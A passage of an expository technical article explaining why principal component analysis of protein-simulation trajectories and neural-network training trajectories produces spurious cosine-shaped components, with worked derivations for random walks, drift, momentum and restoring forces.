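# Spurious principal components in trajectories of proteins and of neural-network weights

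## Trajectories, random walks and principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. Researchers with a thousand measured quantities can often plot their data along two or three of these directions and lose little of the variation. The usual interpretation assumes independent observations, such as the body measurements of many different people. Scientists also apply PCA to a trajectory, the ordered list of positions that one system passes through, and this interpretation can then be badly wrong. Even when a system wanders at random, with no preferred direction, PCA finds a few dominant directions, and the system's position along each of them follows a smooth curve over time.

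Researchers who simulate proteins identified this error around 2000 and developed tests for it. Neural-network researchers now run the same analysis on a network's weights as it trains. These data have the same form as the data from a protein simulation, and some researchers take the leading direction as a sign of what the network has learned.

### One table for proteins and networks

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids that flexes constantly. A molecular dynamics simulation computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats this millions of times or more, recording the positions at regular intervals. Each recorded set of positions is called a snapshot and consists of 3N numbers for N atoms.

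Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993), in *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, analysed 900 picoseconds of simulated lysozyme, an enzyme from hen egg white, in water. They took a snapshot every 0.05 picoseconds, or about 18,000 in all. Tracking one carbon atom per amino acid gave 387 coordinates, and tracking every atom gave 3,792. Because a molecule drifts and tumbles as a whole, researchers first shift and rotate each snapshot onto a reference structure so that only the changes of shape remain, a step that networks do not need.

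A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training changes them slightly after each batch of examples, usually in a direction that lowers the error. Copies of the weights saved at intervals form a trajectory, and each copy is called a snapshot or checkpoint. Lorch (2016), in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, trained a small image classifier with 145,578 weights for 5,000 steps and saved the weights every five steps, giving 1,000 snapshots. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, took 51 checkpoints of a language model with 51 million weights and analysed each of its eight blocks separately, with about 3.1 million coordinates per block.

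Each of these is a table with one row per snapshot and one column per coordinate. The lysozyme table has far more rows than columns, while the network tables have far more columns than rows. PCA uses the same arithmetic for both.

### The analysis step by step

An invented table with three snapshots and four coordinates is enough to show every step.

| Snapshot | Coordinates | After centring | PC1 | PC2 |
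|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3, 0 | −1, −3, −2, −2 | −4 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1, 6, 5, 2 | −2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | −2.83 |
| 3 | 6, 5, 7, 4 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 4 | 1.41 |

The first step is to centre the data by subtracting each column's average (here 3, 4, 5 and 2) from its entries, so that every entry becomes a deviation from the mean position. The next step is to multiply the entries of each pair of columns row by row and add up the products. Dividing these sums by the number of snapshots would give the covariance matrix, but the example omits the division because it rescales every entry equally.

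| | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coord. 1 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Coord. 2 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Coord. 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Coord. 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A large positive entry means that two coordinates move together. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors that it stretches without turning. Multiplying it by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (32, 32, 32, 32), which is 32 times the original vector. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives (12, −12, 0, 0), which is 12 times the original. These stretching factors, or eigenvalues, measure how much squared movement lies along each direction. They add up to 44, which is also the sum of the squared entries in the centred table. The first direction, in which all four coordinates move together, therefore accounts for 32/44, or 73%, of the variance, and the second accounts for the other 27%.

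Projecting the centred snapshots onto a principal direction of length one gives a principal component, a time course with one value per snapshot. The last two columns of the first table show these time courses. Some authors call the direction itself a principal component, but protein researchers mostly call it a mode. *Covariance analysis*, a page in the manual of the widely used simulation program GROMACS, uses "principal components" only for the time courses, as do the following sections.

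Xu subtracts only the starting position instead of centring the data, arguing that displacement from the start is what matters and that centring removes the steady part of it. This is defensible, but it changes the percentages. In the small table, subtracting the first row instead of the averages raises the first direction's share from 73% to 86%. Percentages from centred and uncentred PCA are therefore not comparable.

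### The same components from a matrix of snapshots

The same result can also be obtained by multiplying the rows of the centred table with each other, and most of the theory of the artifact uses this method. Each entry of the resulting matrix is the inner product of two snapshots, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

| | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
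| Snapshot 1 | 18 | −4 | −14 |
| Snapshot 2 | −4 | 8 | −4 |
| Snapshot 3 | −14 | −4 | 18 |

This matrix multiplies (−1, 0, 1) by 32 and (1, −2, 1) by 12, the same two eigenvalues as before. Rescaling the first vector so that its squared entries sum to 32 gives (−4, 0, 4), which is PC1. Rescaling the second so that its squared entries sum to 12 gives PC2.

This agreement holds for any centred table. Let X be the centred table and Xᵀ the same table with rows and columns swapped. Then the coordinate matrix is XᵀX and the snapshot matrix is XXᵀ. Suppose XXᵀu = λu for some non-zero vector u and non-zero number λ. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so Xᵀu is a principal direction with the same eigenvalue. In the example, Xᵀu is (4, 4, 4, 4), which points the same way as (1, 1, 1, 1).

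The second route is also the only practical one for wide tables. A covariance matrix for Lorch's classifier would have about 21 billion entries, compared with one million for the matrix of snapshots. Size already mattered in 1993, when Amadei and colleagues needed 24 seconds of computer time to find the eigenvectors for 387 coordinates and 20.4 hours for 3,792.

After centring, M snapshots can give at most M − 1 directions with any variance, as Hayward and de Groot point out for short protein runs in *Normal Modes and Essential Dynamics*. So 51 checkpoints span at most 50 directions about their mean, even in a space of three million dimensions, and the trajectory necessarily occupies a tiny part of that space. The time courses depend on the data only through the inner products between snapshots, so a protein and a network that moved in entirely different directions would have identical time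 courses if those inner products matched.

### Random walks and independent samples

A random walk is a trajectory in which each position is the previous one plus a random step, independent of all earlier steps and zero on average:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Here xₜ is the position after t steps and ξₜ is the latest step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, use this definition with steps drawn from any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance. For independent samples, the first term on the right is absent, so knowing one position does not help predict the next.

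The snapshot matrix of a random walk differs from that of independent samples. If the walk's steps are unrelated and have an average squared length of one, the expected inner product of its positions at two times, measured from the start, is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of the two times. For example, the positions after 10 and 50 steps share the first 10 steps, so their expected inner product is 10. For independent samples drawn around zero, the expected inner product is zero. In a space of many dimensions, with the randomness spread over most of them, the actual inner products lie close to these expected values. The matrix for independent samples is then nearly zero off its diagonal, while the matrix for the walk has a large smooth pattern that comes entirely from shared steps, and PCA finds this pattern. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that in a long walk of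 this kind, the first component holds about 60% of the variance and traces half a cosine wave.

With independent samples, the covariance matrix estimates a property of the population. If the population is stretched along one direction, a second sample will show the same stretch, within sampling error. A random walk has no fixed population. Its average position over 1,000 steps does not estimate anything, because the average moves as the walk goes on. If the steps are spread evenly over many dimensions, a second walk will also have a dominant direction, but it will be nearly at right angles to the first. Such a direction is a spurious principal mode, meaning that it is prominent because of the time order of the data and would not recur in an independent run.

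PCA does not use the time order of the snapshots. Hayward and de Groot remark that they "may be provided in any order", and list sets of experimentally determined structures as an equally good input. Shuffling the rows of the table leaves the principal directions and their shares of the variance unchanged. Time order still causes the artifact, because each position in the trajectory was built on the one before. Shuffling the rows afterwards does not change the positions themselves, so it cannot serve as a test for the artifact.

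Real systems lie somewhere between the two extremes. Forces hold a folded protein near its shape, so its position eventually stops depending on where it was earlier, and snapshots far enough apart count as independent. However, the simulation may not have run long enough for that, and 18,000 snapshots taken 0.05 picoseconds apart amount to far fewer than 18,000 independent observations. Training is harder to place between the extremes because a network starts at a random point and moves away from it. Lorch proposed treating the snapshots as samples from a "hypothetical distribution" of the weights likely to occur during training. But a single run gives only one path through that distribution, and estimating it would take many runs.

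### Essential dynamics

Protein researchers took up PCA because simulations produced more data on molecular motion than anyone could read. An older technique, normal mode analysis, treats the molecule as vibrating around a single energy minimum, an assumption that fails at body temperature. *Abstract of Talk by Angel E. Garcia* reports that simulated proteins visit many minima, that the transitions between them involve amino acids far apart, and that large motions of single atoms or small groups describe the fluctuations poorly. PCA is used to look for collective motions of many atoms, and it does not assume a single minimum.

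Amadei and colleagues named their version essential dynamics. In lysozyme, 20 of the 387 directions accounted for 90% of the motion, or 35 of 3,792 when all atoms were included. They called the space of the leading directions the essential subspace and treated motion in the rest as small, physically constrained jitter, irrelevant to what the protein does. They also hoped to simulate motion in the essential subspace alone, but Hayward and de Groot report that such attempts met difficulties because the large and small motions were coupled.

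Amadei and colleagues based their case for a link with biological function on the form of the motions as well as their variance. The first five directions produced a large motion at the active site, where the enzyme does its chemistry. Along the first, the entrance to the cleft opened and closed, moving several residues that bind the target molecule, while the two catalytic residues stayed rigid. This suggests a link with function, but the same paper reports that every motion that had not settled to its equilibrium range by the end of the run was within the first ten directions, so the directions that seemed most meaningful were also the ones the simulation had sampled worst. In a second simulation, without water, the active-site motion vanished and most of the movement was in one end of the chain. They concluded that simulations in vacuum are unsuitable for studying biologically relevant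 motions. They may well have been right, but with one run per condition, chance could have produced some of the difference.

### Pictures of training paths

In deep learning, the first aim was to see the path the weights take during training. In Lorch's plots, PC1 rose steadily from start to finish whenever training succeeded, while PC2 rose until about halfway and then fell. The pattern held for two image datasets and several optimisation methods. Some pairs of later components traced circles or Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two oscillations of different frequency draw when plotted against each other. Lorch suggested that training with momentum might behave like a set of damped oscillators, but wrote of the first two components, "We don't yet know what these components represent." Because the pattern stayed the same when the data and the method changed, it probably does not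 reflect something a particular network has learned.

Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, followed a network with 819,557 weights through 200 passes over a set of handwritten digits. Two directions explained 81.39% of the variance and ten explained 95.63%. Lipton also trained five copies from the same starting point, changing only the order of the examples. They ended far apart, with about the same distance between every pair, as independent random walks in a high-dimensional space also do.

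The best-known pictures are in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu, Taylor and colleagues, 2017), which plots training paths over contours of the network's error. Li and colleagues found 40% to 90% of the variation in two dimensions and concluded that the paths are very low-dimensional. As further support, they noted that a random direction captures almost none of the movement. This second argument is weak, because in a space of d dimensions a random direction captures on average 1/d of the variance of any path, including a random walk.

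### From variance to meaning

Researchers in both fields came to infer that a direction holding most of the variance is a real collective motion of the protein, or something the network learned. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explicitly credit Amadei and colleagues with the technique, apply a version of it to the outputs of networks in training, and warn that PCA of time series needs care.

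Recent papers on weights make the inference with varying strength. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that the first two directions hold 78.7% and 16.4% of the variance for one kind of training, and concludes that the projected path gives "a great deal of insight" into the route the optimiser took. Xu finds 78% to 81% in one uncentred direction in every block, calls this direction the backbone, and attributes it to the optimiser. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, describes collective modes of learning, but computes them from the changes between successive checkpoints. This matters because the changes in a random walk are independent samples, even though the positions are not.

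*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studies networks that generalise long after they have memorised their training examples. It finds that 68% to 83% of the variance lies in one direction and calls the evolution of the weights "essentially one-dimensional". It also compares these percentages with those for random walks, and the argument that the direction is genuine depends far more on this comparison than on the percentages themselves.

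## Why a random walk has cosine-shaped principal components

A random walk in many dimensions gives nearly the same percentages every time because its independent steps are nearly perpendicular. If the steps spread evenly over d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions this is 0.01, so the angle is usually within one degree of 90°.

Suppose the steps also have about the same length, taken here as one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two positions is then the number of steps between them. These distances determine the shape of the walk, so any two walks with the same number of steps have almost the same shape and differ only in orientation. PCA lines up the longest extent of this shape with the first axis, the next longest with the second, and so on, so the time courses along these axes are almost the same for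 every walk.

### Four positions on a cube

A walk with four positions and three perpendicular steps is small enough to analyze by hand. Its steps run along three edges of a cube, from one corner to the opposite corner.

| Position | Coordinates | After centring | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 | −0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25, −0.5, −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
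| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, −0.25 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The inner products of the centred positions form the snapshot matrix, shown here multiplied by 8 to avoid fractions.

| | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pos. 1 | 7 | 1 | −3 | −5 |
| Pos. 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Pos. 3 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Pos. 4 | −5 | −3 | 1 | 7 |

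Multiplying this table by (1, −1, −1, 1) gives (4, −4, −4, 4), so (1, −1, −1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4/8, or 0.5. The other two non-zero eigenvalues are 1.707, with an eigenvector proportional to (1, 0.414, −0.414, −1), and 0.293, with one proportional to (0.414, −1, 1, −0.414). The three eigenvalues add up to 2.5, so the first three components account for 68%, 20% and 12% of the variance.

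The numbers in the first vector are proportional to the cosines of 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and 157.5°, which are 0.924, 0.383, −0.383 and −0.924. PC1 is thus half a cosine wave sampled at four equally spaced points, with the sign reversed (PCA leaves the sign arbitrary).

### Walks of any length

For n positions, the proof goes through a simpler matrix D, the second-difference matrix of a chain of n points. For n = 4 it is:

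| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying D by a list of numbers u(1), …, u(n) replaces each number with the sum of its differences from its neighbours. This sum is u(1) − u(2) at the start of the list, u(n) − u(n−1) at the end, and 2u(t) − u(t−1) − u(t+1) everywhere else.

The snapshot matrix G turns out to be the pseudo-inverse of D, which means that the two undo each other on any list that sums to zero. To see why, let B be the matrix that takes successive differences, u(t+1) − u(t), so that D = BᵀB. Let X be the centred table of positions, so that G = XXᵀ, and let R be the table of the n − 1 steps between them. Successive differences between positions are steps, and centring does not change them, so BX = R. Perpendicular steps of length one also satisfy RRᵀ = I, the identity matrix. Therefore

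BGD = BXXᵀBᵀB = RRᵀB = B.

By this equation, GDu has the same successive differences as u for any list u that sums to zero. GDu also sums to zero, because the columns of X do, so GDu = u. Now suppose that Du = μu for some non-zero μ. Then u sums to zero, because the columns of D do, and so Gu = u/μ. The snapshot matrix therefore has the same eigenvectors as D, which is not random, and its non-zero eigenvalues are the reciprocals of those of D.

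The eigenvectors of D are the cosines

uₖ(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, …, n − 1.

In the middle of the chain this follows from the identity cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b. It makes the two neighbours of uₖ(t) add up to 2 cos(πk/n) times uₖ(t), so D multiplies the list by 2 − 2cos(πk/n). The ½ takes care of the ends. It makes the wave symmetric about a point half a step before the first position, so an imaginary neighbour at t = 0 would have the same value as the first position. Leaving it out, as the shortened end row does, therefore changes nothing, and the same holds at the other end. The eigenvalues of G are

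λₖ = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)).

Their sum can be found without trigonometry. The total squared distance of n points from their mean equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, divided by n. In the walk, n − m pairs lie m steps apart, and each has a squared distance of m. Adding up m(n − m) for every m gives n(n² − 1)/6, and dividing by n gives (n² − 1)/6. For n = 4 this is 2.5, as before.

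When x is small, 2 − 2cos x is close to x². In a long walk the leading eigenvalues are therefore close to n²/(π²k²), and dividing by n²/6 gives the share of variance in the kth component:

6/(π²k²).

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first five together explain 89%, and the first twelve explain 95%. The formula does not depend on the length of the walk or the size of its steps.

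### Lissajous curves

The kth principal component contains k/2 periods of a cosine, with an amplitude proportional to 1/k in a long walk. PC1 completes half a period, going from one extreme to the other. PC2 completes a full period at half the amplitude of PC1, and PC3 completes one and a half periods at a third of the amplitude of PC1.

Plotting two of these cosines against each other gives a Lissajous curve. PC1 varies as cos θ, where θ runs from 0° to 180° over the walk. PC2 varies as cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so plotting it against PC1 gives a parabola whose turning point falls halfway through the walk. PC3 varies as cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, so plotting it against PC1 gives an S-shaped cubic. Plotting PC3 against PC2 gives a curve that crosses itself once and forms a loop.

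Lorch saw such figures in network training and suspected damped oscillators, but a random walk draws them with no oscillation in it at all.

### Why the directions do not recur

A principal direction is Xᵀu, a weighted sum of the centred positions, and for a random walk the weights are cosines. Each position is a sum of steps, so the direction is also a weighted sum of steps. Each step's weight is a sum of cosines, which gives a sine. In the kth direction, the step from position s to position s + 1 has a weight proportional to sin(πks/n).

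The weights for the first direction form a single arch. A step in the middle of the walk has the largest weight because it separates the positions into two equal groups, while the first step separates only one position from the rest. On the cube, the three weights are in the ratio 1 : √2 : 1, so the first direction is (0.5, 0.71, 0.5).

In a long walk, each step has only a small weight in the dominant direction. With 1,000 positions and steps of length one, the largest weight is √(2/1000), or about 0.045. The dominant direction is then at least 87° from every step, so it does not describe a movement the system made at any particular time.

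An independent run has the same sine weights but different steps, so its leading direction overlaps with the first run's by about 1/√d, as two random steps would. Every run therefore has the same time courses, but along different directions.

The directions do not even carry over to later parts of the same run. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, ran PCA on the first half of a 100-dimensional walk and measured how much the second half varied along the resulting directions. The first direction largely lost its dominance. When they cut the second half into stretches of 25 positions and averaged the results, every direction had roughly the same variance, which is correct for a walk with no preferred direction. They also simulated a walk that moved ten times as far in 14 of its 100 dimensions as in the rest. Ordinary PCA again put most of the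 variance in one direction, but the split-half method picked out 14, so it can still detect a real preference in the steps.

### Shares without centring

Researchers who subtract only the starting position, as Xu does, get different waves and larger percentages. Let n now count the steps, and measure every position from the start. Each entry of the snapshot matrix is then the smaller of the two times. Its inverse is again a chain matrix, but with a 2 instead of a 1 in the first corner, because the starting point now stays at zero. The eigenvectors are the sines sin(π(2k − 1)t/(2n + 1)), and the eigenvalues are 1/(2 − 2cos(π(2k − 1)/(2n + 1))). They add up to n(n + 1)/2, since the squared distances from the start are 1, 2, …, n. In a long walk, the share of the kth component is

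8/(π²(2k − 1)²).

| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four positions, centred | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Four positions, uncentred | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Long walk, centred | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Long walk, uncentred | 81% | 9% | 3% |

The uncentred share is larger because the total now includes the distance from the start to the mean position, which makes up two thirds of that total in a long walk. PC1 becomes a quarter of a sine wave, rising from zero and levelling off. PC2 reverses direction a third of the way through the walk instead of halfway.

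Xu's analysis was uncentred, so its 78% to 81% should be compared with the 81% expected from an uncentred random walk, not the 61% expected from a centred one. The match does not prove that the training was a random walk, but the percentage alone is not enough to distinguish the training from one.

### The published proofs

Berk Hess, who worked on protein simulations, derived the cosine shape in 2000. According to the GROMACS manual, each principal component of random diffusion is a cosine whose number of periods is half the component's index, and the eigenvalues are inversely proportional to the square of the index.

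Moore and Ahmed came to the problem through influenza research. Other researchers had mapped flu strains so that distance reflects how poorly antibodies against one strain work against another. Two dimensions seemed to be enough, and the map predicted held-out distances about as well as maps with more dimensions did. To test this reasoning, Moore and Ahmed simulated strains wandering at random through 100 dimensions and held out 10% of the distances. Again, adding dimensions beyond two did not improve the predictions, so predicting held-out distances well does not rule out the artifact. Their proof uses the chain matrix D and the total (n² − 1)/6, and is exact for any number of positions when the steps are perpendicular.

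Moore and Ahmed's matrix and total are correct for the centred data that both papers analyse. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tried to correct them, but their replacement matrix and its total of n(n + 1)/2 apply to uncentred data. Dividing the centred eigenvalues by the uncentred total gives shares of 2/(π²k²), which add up to only a third. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein got the correct shares, 6/(π²k²), by requiring them to add up to one.

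A second weak point in their derivation is that they replaced the chain with a ring, or circulant matrix, in which the last position connects back to the first, arguing that very large matrices of the two kinds have the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors. This works for the overall distribution of eigenvalues, but the leading components depend on the ends. The half wave with 61% of the variance exists only because the two ends of a walk are not connected. On a ring, the components would contain whole waves and come in pairs with equal variance, and the first two would each hold about 30%.

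A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote that the analysis by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein had an "extremely precarious level of rigor" and that its conclusions could be trusted only qualitatively. The criticism of the argument was fair, but the reviewer was too pessimistic about the result, because the chain matrix gives the same shares of variance exactly. Both papers report that the first two components account for about 80% of the variance, but the correct figure from their shared formula is 76%.

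Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also checked the formulas by simulating a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the gap between the predicted and observed time courses was generally smaller than the width of the plotted lines. The predicted and observed shares of variance agreed closely, except for a slight excess in the last components, which hold the least variance.

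Economists have the same problem when they use PCA to look for a few common factors behind many time series, such as prices or output figures. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few components account for nearly all the variation even when the data contain no common factors, and that standard criteria for choosing the number of factors support the false conclusion that such factors exist. The *Supplement to "Spurious Factor Analysis"* derives the cosine weights on positions and the sine weights on steps for walks of any finite length. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local to Unit Roots* conjectures that the same thing happens when researchers sample a wide range of continuous processes at high frequency.

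### How many dimensions the effect needs

The cosines appear even when a random walk takes 1,000 steps in 100 dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein state that the walk must have many more dimensions than steps, and the proof above seems to need something similar, because 1,000 perpendicular steps cannot fit into 100 dimensions.

The leading components depend on the steps only through the sine-weighted sums. Only the first few of these sums need to be nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, because the variance falls so quickly with k that the later ones matter little. The cosine of the angle between two such sums is typically about 1/√d, however many steps go into them. A walk of a million steps in 1,000 dimensions therefore still has cosine-shaped leading components.

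The important quantity is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which the random steps spread. It is commonly defined as the square of the sum of the steps' variances along their principal directions, divided by the sum of the squares of those variances. For 100 equal variances, it is 100. Moore and Ahmed's uneven walk also has 100 dimensions, but its effective dimension is only about 16.

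The effective dimension, d, also determines how closely the principal components match cosines. To first order, the squared correlation between a component and its cosine is about 1 − 0.9/d for PC1 and 1 − 3.4/d for PC2, which gives 99% and 97% for d = 100. Later components need more dimensions to match as closely because their eigenvalues lie closer together, so random variation in the steps mixes them more easily.

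*Attribution of Spurious Factors from High-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for data in which each measurement is a whole curve, such as death rates at every age. The cosines and the 6/(π²k²) shares hold in the limit as the effective dimension grows, with no condition on the ratio of time points to series. In this limit, the leading eigenvalues depend only on the total variance of the steps, so the percentages contain no information about the directions in which the steps vary most.

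Nie and colleagues simulated random walks with 200 time points. In one setting, the steps could move in at most 40 independent directions, a fifth of the number of time points, and the first five components still resembled cosines. When the variance was concentrated so that the effective dimension was about nine or less, the components visibly departed from cosines, although the walks were just as random. A poor match to a cosine therefore does not by itself rule out a random walk, because the steps may favour a few directions.

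Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's tests also suggest that a weaker requirement than the one they state is enough. In one test, the walk had 1,000 steps and 1,000 dimensions with unequal variances, which made the effective dimension about 500. The components' shares of the variance still matched the formula closely, except among the smallest components.

For any number of steps and dimensions, the average variance along PC1 is at least 61% of the average total variance. This is because the expected snapshot matrix is the same in any number of dimensions, and the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix is, on average, at least as large as that of its expected matrix. A particular walk in 10 dimensions can still fall well below 61%. Moore and Ahmed simulated walks in 10 and 100 dimensions and found that PC1's mean share of the variance stayed close to the theoretical value at every length, but individual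 walks scattered more widely around it in 10 dimensions.

The number of weights in a neural network is only an upper limit on the effective dimension. A network with 50 million weights could have a low effective dimension if the random part of its training steps lay mostly in a few directions.

Independent noise in each snapshot does surprisingly little to hide the pattern. Onatski and Wang's supplement gives formulas for a random walk recorded with such noise. If the walk has 1,000 snapshots of 1,000 coordinates, and each step is a hundredth of the size of the noise, then by the end it has typically moved only about a third of the noise's size in any one coordinate. A plot of that coordinate would show almost nothing but noise, yet PC1 has a correlation of 0.95 with its half cosine. The correlations of PC2 and PC3 with their own cosines are 0.78 and 0.33, and from PC4 onwards the correlation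 is zero.

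## How drift, momentum, smoothing and restoring forces change the pattern

Neither proteins nor neural networks take purely random steps. A network's error may slope the same way for thousands of steps, many training methods carry part of each step over into the next, and restoring forces keep a folded protein near its shape. These departures from a random walk can greatly change each principal component's share of the variance, but they change the shapes of the leading components much less.

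### Drift

Drift is a constant part of every step. By itself, it moves a system along a straight line at constant speed, so PC1 rises evenly from start to finish. Protein researchers measure how well a component matches the cosine expected from a random walk with the squared correlation between the two, called the cosine content, which ranges from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

Let time t run from 0 to 1. After centring, the straight line is t − ½, and the expected cosine is cos(πt). The calculation needs three integrals over the run:

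∫(t − ½)cos(πt) dt = −2/π²

∫(t − ½)² dt = 1/12

∫cos²(πt) dt = 1/2

Squaring the first integral and dividing by the product of the other two gives 96/π⁴, or about 0.99. A system moving steadily in one direction therefore scores almost as high as one that diffuses randomly, so the shape of PC1 cannot distinguish directed motion from diffusion. The two curves differ mainly at the ends, where only the cosine levels off.

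Drift has a much larger effect on the share of variance. Suppose each step combines a drift of length m, always in the same direction, with random noise of typical length s. Over n snapshots, the noise contributes a total squared distance from the mean of about s²n²/6, as in any random walk. The drift contributes about m²n³/12, the total for n points spaced evenly along a line. The ratio of drift to noise is therefore

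r = m²n/(2s²).

In many dimensions, the noise hardly moves the system along the drift direction, so the two totals simply add up. A half cosine captures 0.99 of the drift's total and 0.61 of the noise's total, which gives an estimate for PC1's share:

(0.99r + 0.61)/(1 + r).

The expected share cannot be lower, because PCA finds the time course that captures the most variance. It can be at most 1.5 percentage points higher, because no time course captures more than all of the drift and 0.61 of the noise. For uncentred PCA, the same calculation applies with 4r/3 in place of r and 0.81 in place of 0.61.

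| Drift relative to noise, 100 snapshots | r | PC1, centred | PC1, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 61% | 81% |
| 5% | 0.125 | 65% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| 14% | 0.98 | 80% | 91% |
| 20% | 2 | 86% | 94% |

With a drift of 14%, a typical step still points about 82° away from the drift direction, so the drift would be hard to see in any single step. Its effect builds up because drift accumulates from step to step while noise partly cancels. In a run ten times as long, a drift of 4.4% would have the same effect. Saving snapshots less often does not change r, because the drift between snapshots grows faster than the noise, by just enough to offset the smaller number of snapshots.

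Even when PC1 holds 80% of the variance, its direction combines drift and noise. In the 14% example, PC1 is about 38° from the drift direction because noise makes up nearly two fifths of its squared length. That noise contribution would be different in another run.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein write in a footnote that, in a long enough walk with drift, PC1 picks out the drift and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without drift. PC2 is still a full cosine wave, not a half cosine with 61% of the remaining variance, because principal components are uncorrelated with each other over time and PC1 already has nearly the shape of a half cosine. PC2 holds about 38% of the variance left after PC1, nearly the same fraction as in a walk without drift. Finding cosines in the remaining components therefore does not show whether PC1 came from drift or diffusion.

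### Momentum

Training methods with momentum keep a running velocity. At each step the velocity shrinks to a fraction γ of its previous value, receives a new random push, and moves the system:

vₜ = γvₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + vₜ

A push keeps acting for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the eigenvalues for this process. With θ = πk/n, their formula factorises into

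λₖ = 1/[(2 − 2cos θ)(1 + γ² − 2γcos θ)].

The first factor in the denominator is the same as for a walk without momentum. In a long walk, cos θ is close to 1 for the leading components, so the second factor is close to (1 − γ)² for all of them. Momentum of 0.9 thus makes their variances about 100 times larger but leaves the kth component's share of the total variance at 6/(π²k²).

In a short walk the second factor matters more. It grows with k, so it reduces the variance of the later components, which describe fast changes that momentum smooths out. For γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, PC1's share rises to about three quarters. A researcher who saw only this percentage might suspect a drift of about 10% of the noise. A longer run would help distinguish the two explanations, because the effect of drift grows with the length of the run while the effect of momentum fades.

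Distances between snapshots can also distinguish these cases. In a pure random walk, the average squared distance between two snapshots divided by the number of steps between them is constant. With drift, this ratio keeps rising as the gap between snapshots widens. With momentum, it rises at first and then levels off, at about 19 times its single-step value when γ = 0.9.

Simulations by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched their formula closely, except in the leading components at γ = 0.999. At that value, a push lasts about as long as the run, so the velocity never reaches its typical size. If pushes last much longer than the run and the walk starts from rest, PC1 holds about 96% of the variance, even though every push is random.

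### A restoring force

The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is a random walk with a force that pulls it back towards a centre in proportion to its distance:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The parameter α is the strength of the pull. The process is an ordinary random walk when α = 0, and its positions are independent samples when α = 1. It is a simple model of a protein held near one shape, or of a network near a minimum of its error. In the network, gradient descent moves the weights back toward the minimum, and the random choice of training examples adds the noise.

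If the process starts at the centre and its random steps have a typical length of one, its expected squared distance from the centre after t steps is

[1 − (1 − α)²ᵗ]/[α(2 − α)].

Early on, the mean squared distance from the centre, in squared step lengths, is close to t, as in a random walk, because the pull is weak near the centre. Later it levels off at 1/(α(2 − α)). A free random walk would take that many steps to get as far, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use this number to mark the end of the diffusive phase. For α = 0.01, it is about 50 steps, and the final distance is about 7 step lengths.

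Such a process keeps crossing its centre in one dimension, but in thousands of dimensions it practically never returns there, because it would have to be near the centre in every dimension at once. It wanders over a thin shell around the centre. Averaging its positions estimates the centre well only when the run is much longer than the diffusive phase, because positions closer together in time than that lie on the same side of the shell.

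The restoring force also flattens the distribution of variance. The preprint by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein gives the eigenvalues as

1/[1 + (1 − α)² − 2(1 − α)cos(2πk/n)].

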